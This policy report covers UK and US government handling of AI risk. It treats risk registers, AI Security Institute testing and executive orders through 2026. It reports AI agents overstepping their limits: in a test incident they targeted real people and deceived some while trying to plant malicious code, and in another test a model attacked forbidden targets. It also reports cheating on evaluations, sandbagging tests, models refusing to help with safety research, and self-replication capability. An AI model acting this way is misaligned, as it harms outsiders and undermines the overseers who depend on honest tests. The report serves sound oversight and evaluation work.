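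The government groups its most sensitive risks and publishes only the average score for each group. The group for cyberattacks on infrastructure includes an attack that forces a controlled shutdown at one nuclear power site and another that interrupts one region's fuel supply.

A group of scenarios can have a moderate average impact score even when one of them is catastrophic. Suppose a group contains five scenarios with impact scores of 5, 3, 3, 2 and 2, which average 3. If the scores reflect deaths, the first scenario kills more than 1,000 people and the other four kill at most 480 in total.

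AI affects this calculation mainly by increasing attackers' capability. The UK government wrote in its guide to the 2026 register that AI can automate the launch of cyberattacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lowers the barrier for new attackers. Yet the infrastructure group's position on the chart did not change between 2025 and 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact for new scenarios involving data centres, water companies and police systems. These ratings are probably the group's average again.

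AI may have made a difference even if a score is unchanged. The probability of an attack could rise from 6% to 24% and stay in the same band. Better defences could also have offset part of the attackers' gains.

The published scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are even harder to connect with AI. In 2025 the larger attacks scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, or 1–5%. On the 2026 chart their likelihood is below 1%. Worry about AI and biology has not produced a higher public score, even though AI developers were adding safeguards against biological misuse over roughly the same period. The lower likelihood is compatible with that worry, because the group also includes attacks unrelated to AI, and a change in which attacks it includes could have moved the average.

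### AI as a chronic risk

AI first appeared in the UK register in August 2023, Tech Monitor reported. The government listed it as a chronic risk, outside the matrix, and did the same in 2025. The 2025 edition has only a few lines on it. The government wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", such as more misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, lost economic competitiveness.

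The July 2026 edition added seven risks, according to Defence Online (2026). Several involve digital systems, but none is specifically an AI risk. In the accompanying guide, the UK government still gave AI as an example of a chronic risk and left it off the list of most significant risks, which includes pandemics, power cuts, heatwaves and cyberattacks.

AI can still influence the scores indirectly. Whenever officials update the register, the department responsible for a risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, could make that risk worse. The department responsible for a cyberattack scenario therefore has to consider AI, but readers cannot see how much AI changed the score.

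This arrangement works reasonably well for misuse. A terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon, or a criminal who uses it to attack a water company, fits an existing scenario with a human attacker. No such scenario covers an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes. If it suddenly disabled a power network, the event would need an emergency response, which would make it acute by the government's definition. The chronic label fits only the slower route to loss of control, in which people gradually hand over their decisions to AI.

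### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025, having previously kept it classified. It assigns no probabilities because, the government explained, chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes traditional probability-based assessments less effective. Unlike a flood, which either happens in the next five years or doesn't, AI's effect on employment has no single starting point, so it is unclear what a 10% chance of it would mean.

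Officials instead reviewed published evidence and had academics and other departments challenge it. They then drew on existing scenarios and held workshops to explore possible futures, and finally mapped how the risks could affect each other and which emergencies they could make worse. The result helps organisations test their plans, but ministers can't use it to judge whether AI deserves more money than antibiotic resistance.

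The four-page AI entry focuses on frontier AI. It describes current harms including biased outputs, corrupted training data, privacy, copyright, disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material. It also covers lost jobs, lower tax revenue, global inequality and energy use. In the short term, the government expected AI-made disinformation to increase mistrust and open models to help less skilled attackers. In the longer term, it was uncertain about the scale of job losses and about an AI arms race between countries.

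Catastrophic misuse appears only in a diagram linking AI to other risks. One link is that frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons", and another is between AI and more sophisticated cyberattacks. The entry includes a warning that AI could advance faster than safety measures, but nothing about loss of control.

Other parts of the British state were already working on loss of control. The government had commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control emergencies. RAND published the study in the same month as the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, and a House of Lords Library briefing described it for a debate in January 2026. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, raised possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that evade human control in his annual threat update. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but thought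 it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm.

### The unpublished AI risk register

The government's loss-of-control scenarios are in a different register. In answer to a question about the next *National Risk Register* on 25 February 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis said that the science and technology department keeps its own AI risk register. He said it covers the full spectrum of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, including loss of control.

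The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up a team called the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 and introduced its AI risk register the same year, the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament. In early 2024, DSIT told MPs that the register gave the likelihood and impact of each risk, and promised a call for evidence from that spring. When asked separately how many risks the register contained, DSIT gave no number but repeated a commitment to start publishing it in spring 2024.

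The government does not appear to have published the register. Labour took office that July, and in December a member of the House of Lords asked whether the new government would go ahead with it. Lord Vallance, a minister, replied that the register already existed and that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks. More than a year later, Jarvis confirmed that the register included loss of control, but he described no scenario and gave no score.

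Ministers have said little more since, and AI's place in the public register is much the same as before Jarvis's answer. On 5 March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered a question about how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control. He said many experts take the possibility seriously and pointed to research by the AI Security Institute. In July the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) listed AI among the country's longer-term challenges, citing the economy, jobs, cyberattacks and deepfakes.

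If DSIT still scores every entry, officials have estimated the likelihood and impact of losing control of AI, but outsiders can't tell whether they consider it a remote possibility or one of the country's gravest risks. Secrecy is easier to defend for attacks than for accidents, because a detailed scenario might help an attacker. Details of the government's defences against an accident could still be sensitive, though.

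### Registers in other countries

Britain leaves AI out of its scored scenarios, and four other national assessments from 2019 to 2023 also did not make AI a separate hazard category.

| Country | Assessment | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Civil protection directorate's *Analyses of Crisis Scenarios* (2019) | No AI scenario, but includes cyberattacks |
| Switzerland | Federal civil protection office's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland* (2020) | Not among the 44 hazards, which include a cyberattack |
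| Netherlands | National risk analysis (2022) | Not a separate theme, but cyber threats are |
| Canada | First public *National Risk Profile* (2023) | Outside its scope, which was earthquakes, wildfires and floods |

The first three came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they show how planners saw AI before it became a major political subject and are poor evidence of what those governments think now. The Canadian profile covers only natural hazards.

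The Swiss method also lets officials include a scenario without claiming to know its frequency. They estimate how often natural and technical disasters will occur, but for deliberate acts such as terrorism they rate plausibility instead. A government could treat loss of control the same way, though a plausibility rating would still depend on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely about this risk.

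### RAND's assessment of global catastrophes

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the government to assess the risk of events that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. The assessment must cover the next 30 years and give separate figures for likelihood and consequences where credible ones are possible.

RAND prepared *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2024) for the Department of Homeland Security. It examines AI alongside five threats that governments have studied for decades: asteroid and comet impacts, severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

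There was much more evidence about some risks than others. Geologists can use traces of past eruptions to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, and historians have records of many pandemics. No full-scale nuclear war has occurred, but analysts know a good deal about the weapons and past crises. An AI catastrophe has no comparable record, and Willis and colleagues treated its likelihood as highly uncertain.

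Willis and colleagues also treated AI as a danger that could make others worse, including nuclear war and pandemics. This resembles the British practice of asking risk owners how AI affects their scenarios. But they assessed AI separately as well, and considered the possibility that people would lose the ability to direct important systems and institutions, a scenario that does not appear on the British matrix.

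The longer horizon makes a large difference to the likelihood score. An event with a constant 0.1% chance of happening each year has a chance of just under 0.2% over two years, 0.5% over five and about 3% over 30. On the British bands, those chances would score 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

### The trouble with unprecedented risks

Loss of control doesn't fit the British method for estimating likelihood. Officials can't extrapolate from past cases, because there are no known ones. They can't assess an attacker's intent either, unless a person set the system loose. It is also unclear which period they should use. The government assesses accidents over five years but attacks over only two, because malicious threats can change quickly. An AI system pursuing goals that nobody intended resembles an accident, but it might adapt to defences as an attacker does, and AI capabilities also change quickly.

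The reasonable worst case is also hard to define for loss of control, because officials must first exclude highly unlikely versions of the event. They can use rainfall records and maps to do this for river flooding, but some experts on loss of control would exclude human extinction as far-fetched, while others consider it the main reason to study the subject. The score would therefore depend largely on which scenario officials chose.

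Covid-19 showed that a familiar category can also mislead planners. The UK government had long identified a pandemic as one of the most serious risks to the country, but before 2023 its published worst case assumed an illness like influenza. It had expected a plan for influenza to overlap considerably with plans for other respiratory diseases. In 2024, the public inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The Cabinet Office says officials have since broadened their approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread.

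A high position on the risk matrix does not guarantee good preparation. If officials added a single AI scenario, planners might prepare for that version and neglect others. Using several scenarios would reduce this danger, as it now does for pandemics, but officials would have to score each one on weak evidence.

### The case for keeping registers as they are

The main defence of the present system is that emergency planners often don't need to know the cause of a disaster. The UK government chooses a representative set of risks, rather than listing every possible one, and uses it to prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. A hospital needs backup power whether the grid fails because of a storm, a hostile state or an AI system, so a generator is worth buying even if nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-caused failure.

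Businesses, charities and local planners also use the register, but they can do little about how an AI company trains its models. A loss-of-control score based mostly on guesswork could make the matrix less useful to them and could cast doubt on the better-supported scores for floods and storms on the same chart. Keeping AI in a specialist register lets people with the relevant expertise revise the estimates as models change.

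This is a good argument about the immediate consequences of a disaster, but it doesn't cover prevention. Stockpiling generators does nothing to stop an AI system from escaping control. The response could also differ because, unlike a storm, an AI system that was still running might interfere with engineers' repairs to the network or attack something else.

Someone would have to recognise that an AI system was responsible, find the computers it was using and shut it down. RAND's 2025 study for the British government addressed gaps in the ability to do this. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that developers have procedures for raising the alarm and rapid ways to contain a system, and that governments consider making it mandatory to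 report loss-of-control incidents.

Even without a likelihood score, a published scenario could show cloud-computing firms, network operators and local responders what the government might ask of them. The government could publish it alongside the *National Risk Register* without changing its matrix.

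## Government testing of AI models

Officials who score a cyberattack for a risk register must estimate what attackers could do, and government testers can measure part of this directly by giving AI models the tasks an attacker would face. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. Its American counterpart, known until 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller and now publishes little about individual models.

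### What the institutes test and why

AISI measures how well models can hack, help with chemistry and biology, and work autonomously. It also tests companies' safeguards and tracks abilities that could help a model evade human control. It studies social effects closely tied to growing capabilities, such as persuasion and emotional dependence, but not more diffuse economic and environmental ones. AISI includes loss of control because of its possible severity, and considers its likelihood uncertain.

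In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute, gave it a team on criminal misuse, and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Much of its testing predates the change. AISI's list of published posts shows that by May 2024 it was already testing cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, along with safeguards. Since the renaming it has added work on fraud, cybercrime and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and it still studies persuasion and flattery by chatbots.

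The US Commerce Department renamed its AI institute CAISI in June 2025 and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also asked CAISI to check foreign AI systems, including for hidden back doors. Some of this work had already begun. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes more than a year of joint evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. In a newer project testing the security of OpenAI's products, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time.

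The American institute changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Two former officials said a White House office had asked the center's staff to report to it informally, and critics fear this could lead to altered or suppressed findings. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

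It still publishes guidance. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. Its parent agency also released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) Outsiders can't learn from guidance what a particular model can do, so most of the public evidence from government tests now comes from Britain.

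### Cyber puzzles and the doubling time

In AISI's shorter cyber tests, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. A program can check the flag, so no one has to judge the answer.

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and two years later they completed about half. Expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years of experience, and no model could complete one before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

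To measure the trend, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

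The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust. Leaving out any single model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and data from METR, an American non-profit, give 4.2 months for software tasks. But the puzzles are now too easy to show how good the best models are. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

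### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attack requires many steps in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and move through.

| Range | Design | First completion AISI reported |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a corporate network without active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026, 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Attack involving industrial equipment | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026, 3 of 10 attempts |
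| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted route in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026, every completed run |

AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the first completion matters more than the exact rate.

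The range was an easy target because it had no defensive software and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

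This is strong evidence that the models can navigate an unfamiliar network on their own, but the test conditions favoured them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several of AISI's caveats. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was responding to the attack, and one standard Windows protection was disabled. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

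According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But it also told organisations to treat cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That would include its own May 2025 assessment, which judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely in the period to 2027. The result came from a simulation, so it can't refute a forecast about real attacks, but the forecast now looks less reliable.

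Test scores are a poor guide to how much harm a model will cause. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. Safeguards may have helped prevent one, and attackers may need time to adopt a new tool. But attackers may soon be able to get similar models without safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

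### Chemistry and biology

In chemistry and biology, AISI began with written questions about experiments, techniques and the output of scientific software. It compared the models with people who had PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024. By late 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than the biologists, which implies a score of roughly 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts.

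To test whether models could plan experiments as well as answer questions, AISI asked them to write full laboratory protocols. Other AI models graded the protocols on a ten-point scale, and AISI had some carried out in a laboratory to check the grading. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

In a separate study, the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using AI as for people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds can make an effect look larger than it is. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the AI group's success rate would be about 34%, or 3.4 times as high.

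Evidence about physical laboratory work is more limited. AISI reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But more motivated novices may have both used the model more and been more likely to succeed anyway. AISI's public account also gives no success rates. Hong and colleagues' trial of 153 novices, which had a comparison group, found no clear benefit from using a model on its core tasks.

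Written tests remain popular because they are much cheaper. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. About 30 models averaged roughly 50%, and the best scored 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered questions even when they identified potential harmful uses.

AISI has also tested how well companies' safeguards block biological questions. It found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Safeguards were often much stronger against biological misuse than against other misuse.

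These safeguards depend on the developer controlling access, so they offer little protection for open models. In October 2026, AISI examined the alternative of removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models. This was effective, but further training could undo it.

### Self-replication and sabotage

AISI tests whether models have the abilities they would need to escape human control, because letting a loss of control happen would be unsafe. One of these abilities is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. AISI divides self-replication into smaller tasks, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check.

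The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 such tasks. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. They were better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves and staying in place.

AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without being noticed. If a real attempt needed ten independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all ten 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Retrying failed steps would improve its chances but might attract attention.

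A model with these abilities might never try to use them, so AISI also tests how models behave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether four frontier models, in the role of coding assistants at an AI company, would sabotage safety research. The study found no confirmed case of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with the research.

AISI also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Models can do this when told to. An automated search of more than 2,700 past test transcripts found none in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform. The search would miss a model that did not write down its intention.

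### The findings of August and September 2026

AISI's clearest evidence of unsanctioned behaviour came from a cyber test that was not designed to look for it. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in total. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 actions, across 10 of those runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

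Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and an error in some runs made it seem that the agents could complete the task only by going beyond its limits. These conditions explain part of the behaviour, but some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

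The incident did not meet the usual definition of loss of control. The agents were pursuing the goal AISI had given them, did not break out of their test environment, and stopped when staff shut them down. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

In September AISI tested for similar behaviour in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters again off, completed an attack on simulated targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

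GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. Poor instructions could therefore explain some of the attacks. But the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state explicitly which targets were permitted.

### When models recognise the test

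AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September results. A model that detects it is in a simulation may behave better than it would elsewhere, because it has learned what testers want, or worse, because it treats the targets as fictional. AISI also could not establish exactly when the agents in the July incident recognized that they were dealing with real people.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and models without the tendency always pass the test. If the test catches 90% of models that have the tendency, a pass reduces the probability to about 2%. If it catches only 20% of them because most recognise the test and behave well, a pass reduces the probability only to about 17%. Officials see the same result in both cases, and they usually don't know the catch rate.

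Cyber tests have a milder version of this problem. A model may underperform on purpose, but it can't fake a successful break-in as easily as it can fake good behaviour. Automatic scoring can still miss cheating, because a program can check a flag without checking how the model got it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators also have to read what the models did.

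### Whether ease of measurement steers priority

Cyber tests are also cheap to repeat. At the median cost, 12 runs of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000, though building the range took five months. A laboratory trial of biological uplift, like Hong and colleagues', needs weeks of work by many participants each time. Still, being able to count cyberattacks may not be the reason governments worry about them most.

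The choice of domains doesn't suggest that AISI picked risks because they were easy to test. The UK government had named cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as dangers in October 2023, before AISI had tested anything. The government told AISI not to focus on bias, even though researchers already had standard tests for bias in language models that are cheap to run. AISI has also kept working on biology and loss of control, although they are difficult to test.

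Ease of measurement matters more once a government has chosen which domains to test. The NCSC could tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments as soon as AISI published its result for Zero Energy. No test of loss of control could justify such specific advice, so ministers who want numbers will hear more about hacking. The American instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" goes further. It limits attention to risks that can be measured, so a danger that nobody knows how to test for may never qualify, however serious it is.

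Testers also tend to study the parts of a danger that they can score. The gradual handover of decisions to AI lacks the clear end points of AISI's self-replication tasks. AISI has begun to measure this handover by classifying more than 1,000 publicly available tools that connect AI agents to financial services. New tools gave agents increasing autonomy between December 2024 and July 2025. This shows what developers offered, but not how many people used the tools or whether those people could still manage without them.

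The July incident suggests that cyber tests can also provide evidence about loss of control, so attention to one need not come at the expense of the other. Agents attempting a long hacking task have many opportunities to exceed their instructions, and the test records what they do. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

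## US federal directives from Executive Order 14110 onwards

US presidents and their officials have issued many instructions on AI since 2023, including the one to focus on "demonstrable" risks. Executive orders and presidential memoranda show a president's priorities through the tasks they assign, the agencies they choose and the deadlines they set.

Federal directives are political choices, so they are weak evidence of how likely a danger is. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main AI order, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, although the risk of a cyberattack or a biased hiring system had not changed.

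Deadlines can also be a misleading guide to priorities. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued and President Trump revoked, gave officials 30 days to convene a task force on hiring AI specialists, 180 days to report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and 365 days to report on AI in criminal justice. The hiring deadline presumably came first because convening a task force takes less time than writing a study, not because Biden considered hiring more urgent than weapons.

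### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), runs to 36 pages. Its central term is "dual-use foundation model", which means a large general-purpose model that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Biden gave three examples of how a model could pose such a risk:

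- It could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear).
- It could enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- It could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The order does not rank these dangers. Its definition treats a model that evades human control the same as one that helps a novice make nerve gas. In the same month, the UK government called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical and hotly disputed. The American wording is narrower, though, because it covers evasion by deception but leaves out people gradually handing over their decisions to AI. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, because someone might remove them.

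Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to make developers report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until the government wrote testing guidelines, developers had to report any results on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication.

The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Specialised biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the higher threshold would have missed nearly all of them. The lower one therefore may not mean that officials were especially afraid of biology.

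The order also covers many harms short of catastrophe. Biden wrote that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation. He included a section on civil rights, with tasks on hiring, housing and public benefits, and told the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling AI-generated images and text.

The order assigned the 180-day weapons study to the Department of Homeland Security, which published its report on AI and CBRN threats in June 2024. The department warned that advances in AI could lower the barriers to planning and carrying out an attack for people at every skill level. Because the president had told the department to study CBRN threats, the report isn't evidence that they deserved more attention than other dangers.

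### The memorandum of October 2024

A year later, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) divided the testing of AI models among agencies. According to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, the National Security Agency (NSA) was to handle cyber threats and the Department of Energy nuclear and radiological ones. The Department of Homeland Security would lead on chemical and biological threats, working with other agencies.

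The US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, would run voluntary tests of models before their release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Biden told it to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests had to examine whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities.

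System autonomy had weaker institutional support than the other subjects. The NSA and the Department of Energy are large organisations that had worked on cyber and nuclear threats long before chatbots became a concern. According to Lawfare, autonomy was assigned only to the AI Safety Institute, which was less than a year old. A new president could drop the subject by changing the institute's instructions.

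The timing was also bad for every subject, because Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. The 180-day testing task therefore fell to his successor, as did a roadmap for classified tests of biological threats. The Center for Health Security (2024), a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, gives the roadmap's deadline as 210 days, which fell in May 2025.

### Revocation and the word "demonstrable"

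The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Executive Order 14148 rescinded Executive Order 14110 as part of a general list of Biden-era orders and memoranda. Trump did not argue in Executive Order 14148 that AI-assisted weapons were less dangerous than Biden had thought. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the AI order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

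Three days later Trump signed another order, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In it he directed officials to review everything done under Executive Order 14110 and to write an action plan within 180 days. The October memorandum was not on the list of rescissions, but the review covered it because Biden had issued it to fulfil a requirement of Executive Order 14110.

In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave examples of "demonstrable risks" for the renamed institute. It listed the first three of the institute's four subjects from the October memorandum, in the same order, and omitted the fourth, system autonomy.

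The list begins with "such as", so it did not forbid the institute from studying autonomy. The omission is still significant, because an official who started from the old list would have had to delete autonomy from it. The word "demonstrable" may explain the deletion, since nobody had seen an AI system escape human control, but biosecurity stayed on the list even though nobody had seen an AI-enabled biological attack either.

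### The AI Action Plan

The account changes again seven weeks later, in July 2025. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, devotes a passage to "interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a given output. Control research looks for ways to keep a model within limits even if it behaves badly, and robustness research makes models harder to trick.

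The Trump administration acknowledged in the plan that developers often can't explain a model's output and that this makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. It recommended a research programme led by DARPA, working with the renamed institute and the National Science Foundation.

The stated reason for the research was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. The passage is therefore in the part of the plan on innovation, while the passages on weapons and cyberattacks are in the part on international security. The administration did not present loss of control as a catastrophe to prevent, but someone who feared one would ask for much the same research. Loss of control had in effect moved from the list of tests to the list of research projects.

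The plan's position on weapons is close to Biden's. The administration wrote that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and it added explosives to the list. It recommended that any institution with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. Biden had also tied federal research funding to DNA screening.

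The plan differed most from earlier policy in its treatment of social harms. It recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It still addressed fake media, but mainly as a problem of evidence in court.

Federal policy continued to address bias but reversed the meaning of the term. Biden had been concerned about systems that treat people worse because of their race, sex or disability. The Trump administration wanted the government to buy only models free from "top-down ideological bias". Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), argues that laws against discrimination could themselves cause bias. It criticises a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", arguing that the law may force models to give false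 answers.

### Executive Order 14409 and the move towards cyber

Trump signed his most important order on AI risks on 2 June 2026, about two months after Claude Mythos Preview's breakthrough in AISI's cyber tests. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called it a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach. The order gives central roles to the NSA and the Treasury, directs agencies to strengthen federal cyber defences within 30 days, and creates a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity.

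The Congressional Research Service lists other tasks that fit the same pattern: creating new routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists, due within 60 days, and prioritising the prosecution of AI-assisted cybercrime, with no deadline set.

The order also creates a category called "covered frontier models". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that agencies are to use a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which models belong to it. Developers may then choose to give the government access 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not require companies to get a license or approval.

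This test is much narrower than the 2023 one. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would have met Biden's definition, but a benchmark that measures only hacking would miss it. The difference may be small for general-purpose models, because those that are best at hacking also tend to be good at biology. It matters more for the specialised biological tools that Biden had tried to cover with his lower threshold.

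Outsiders can't tell whether officials have filled this gap elsewhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asks Trump to publish the framework for reviewing models. The coalition of advocacy groups behind it objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. The case for keeping the list of dangers under review secret is weaker than the case for keeping benchmarks secret, since a published benchmark could help attackers and let developers train for the test.

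### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence". The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so for now a federal paper on "super intelligence" may be about a system as ordinary as a spam filter rather than a machine that outthinks people.

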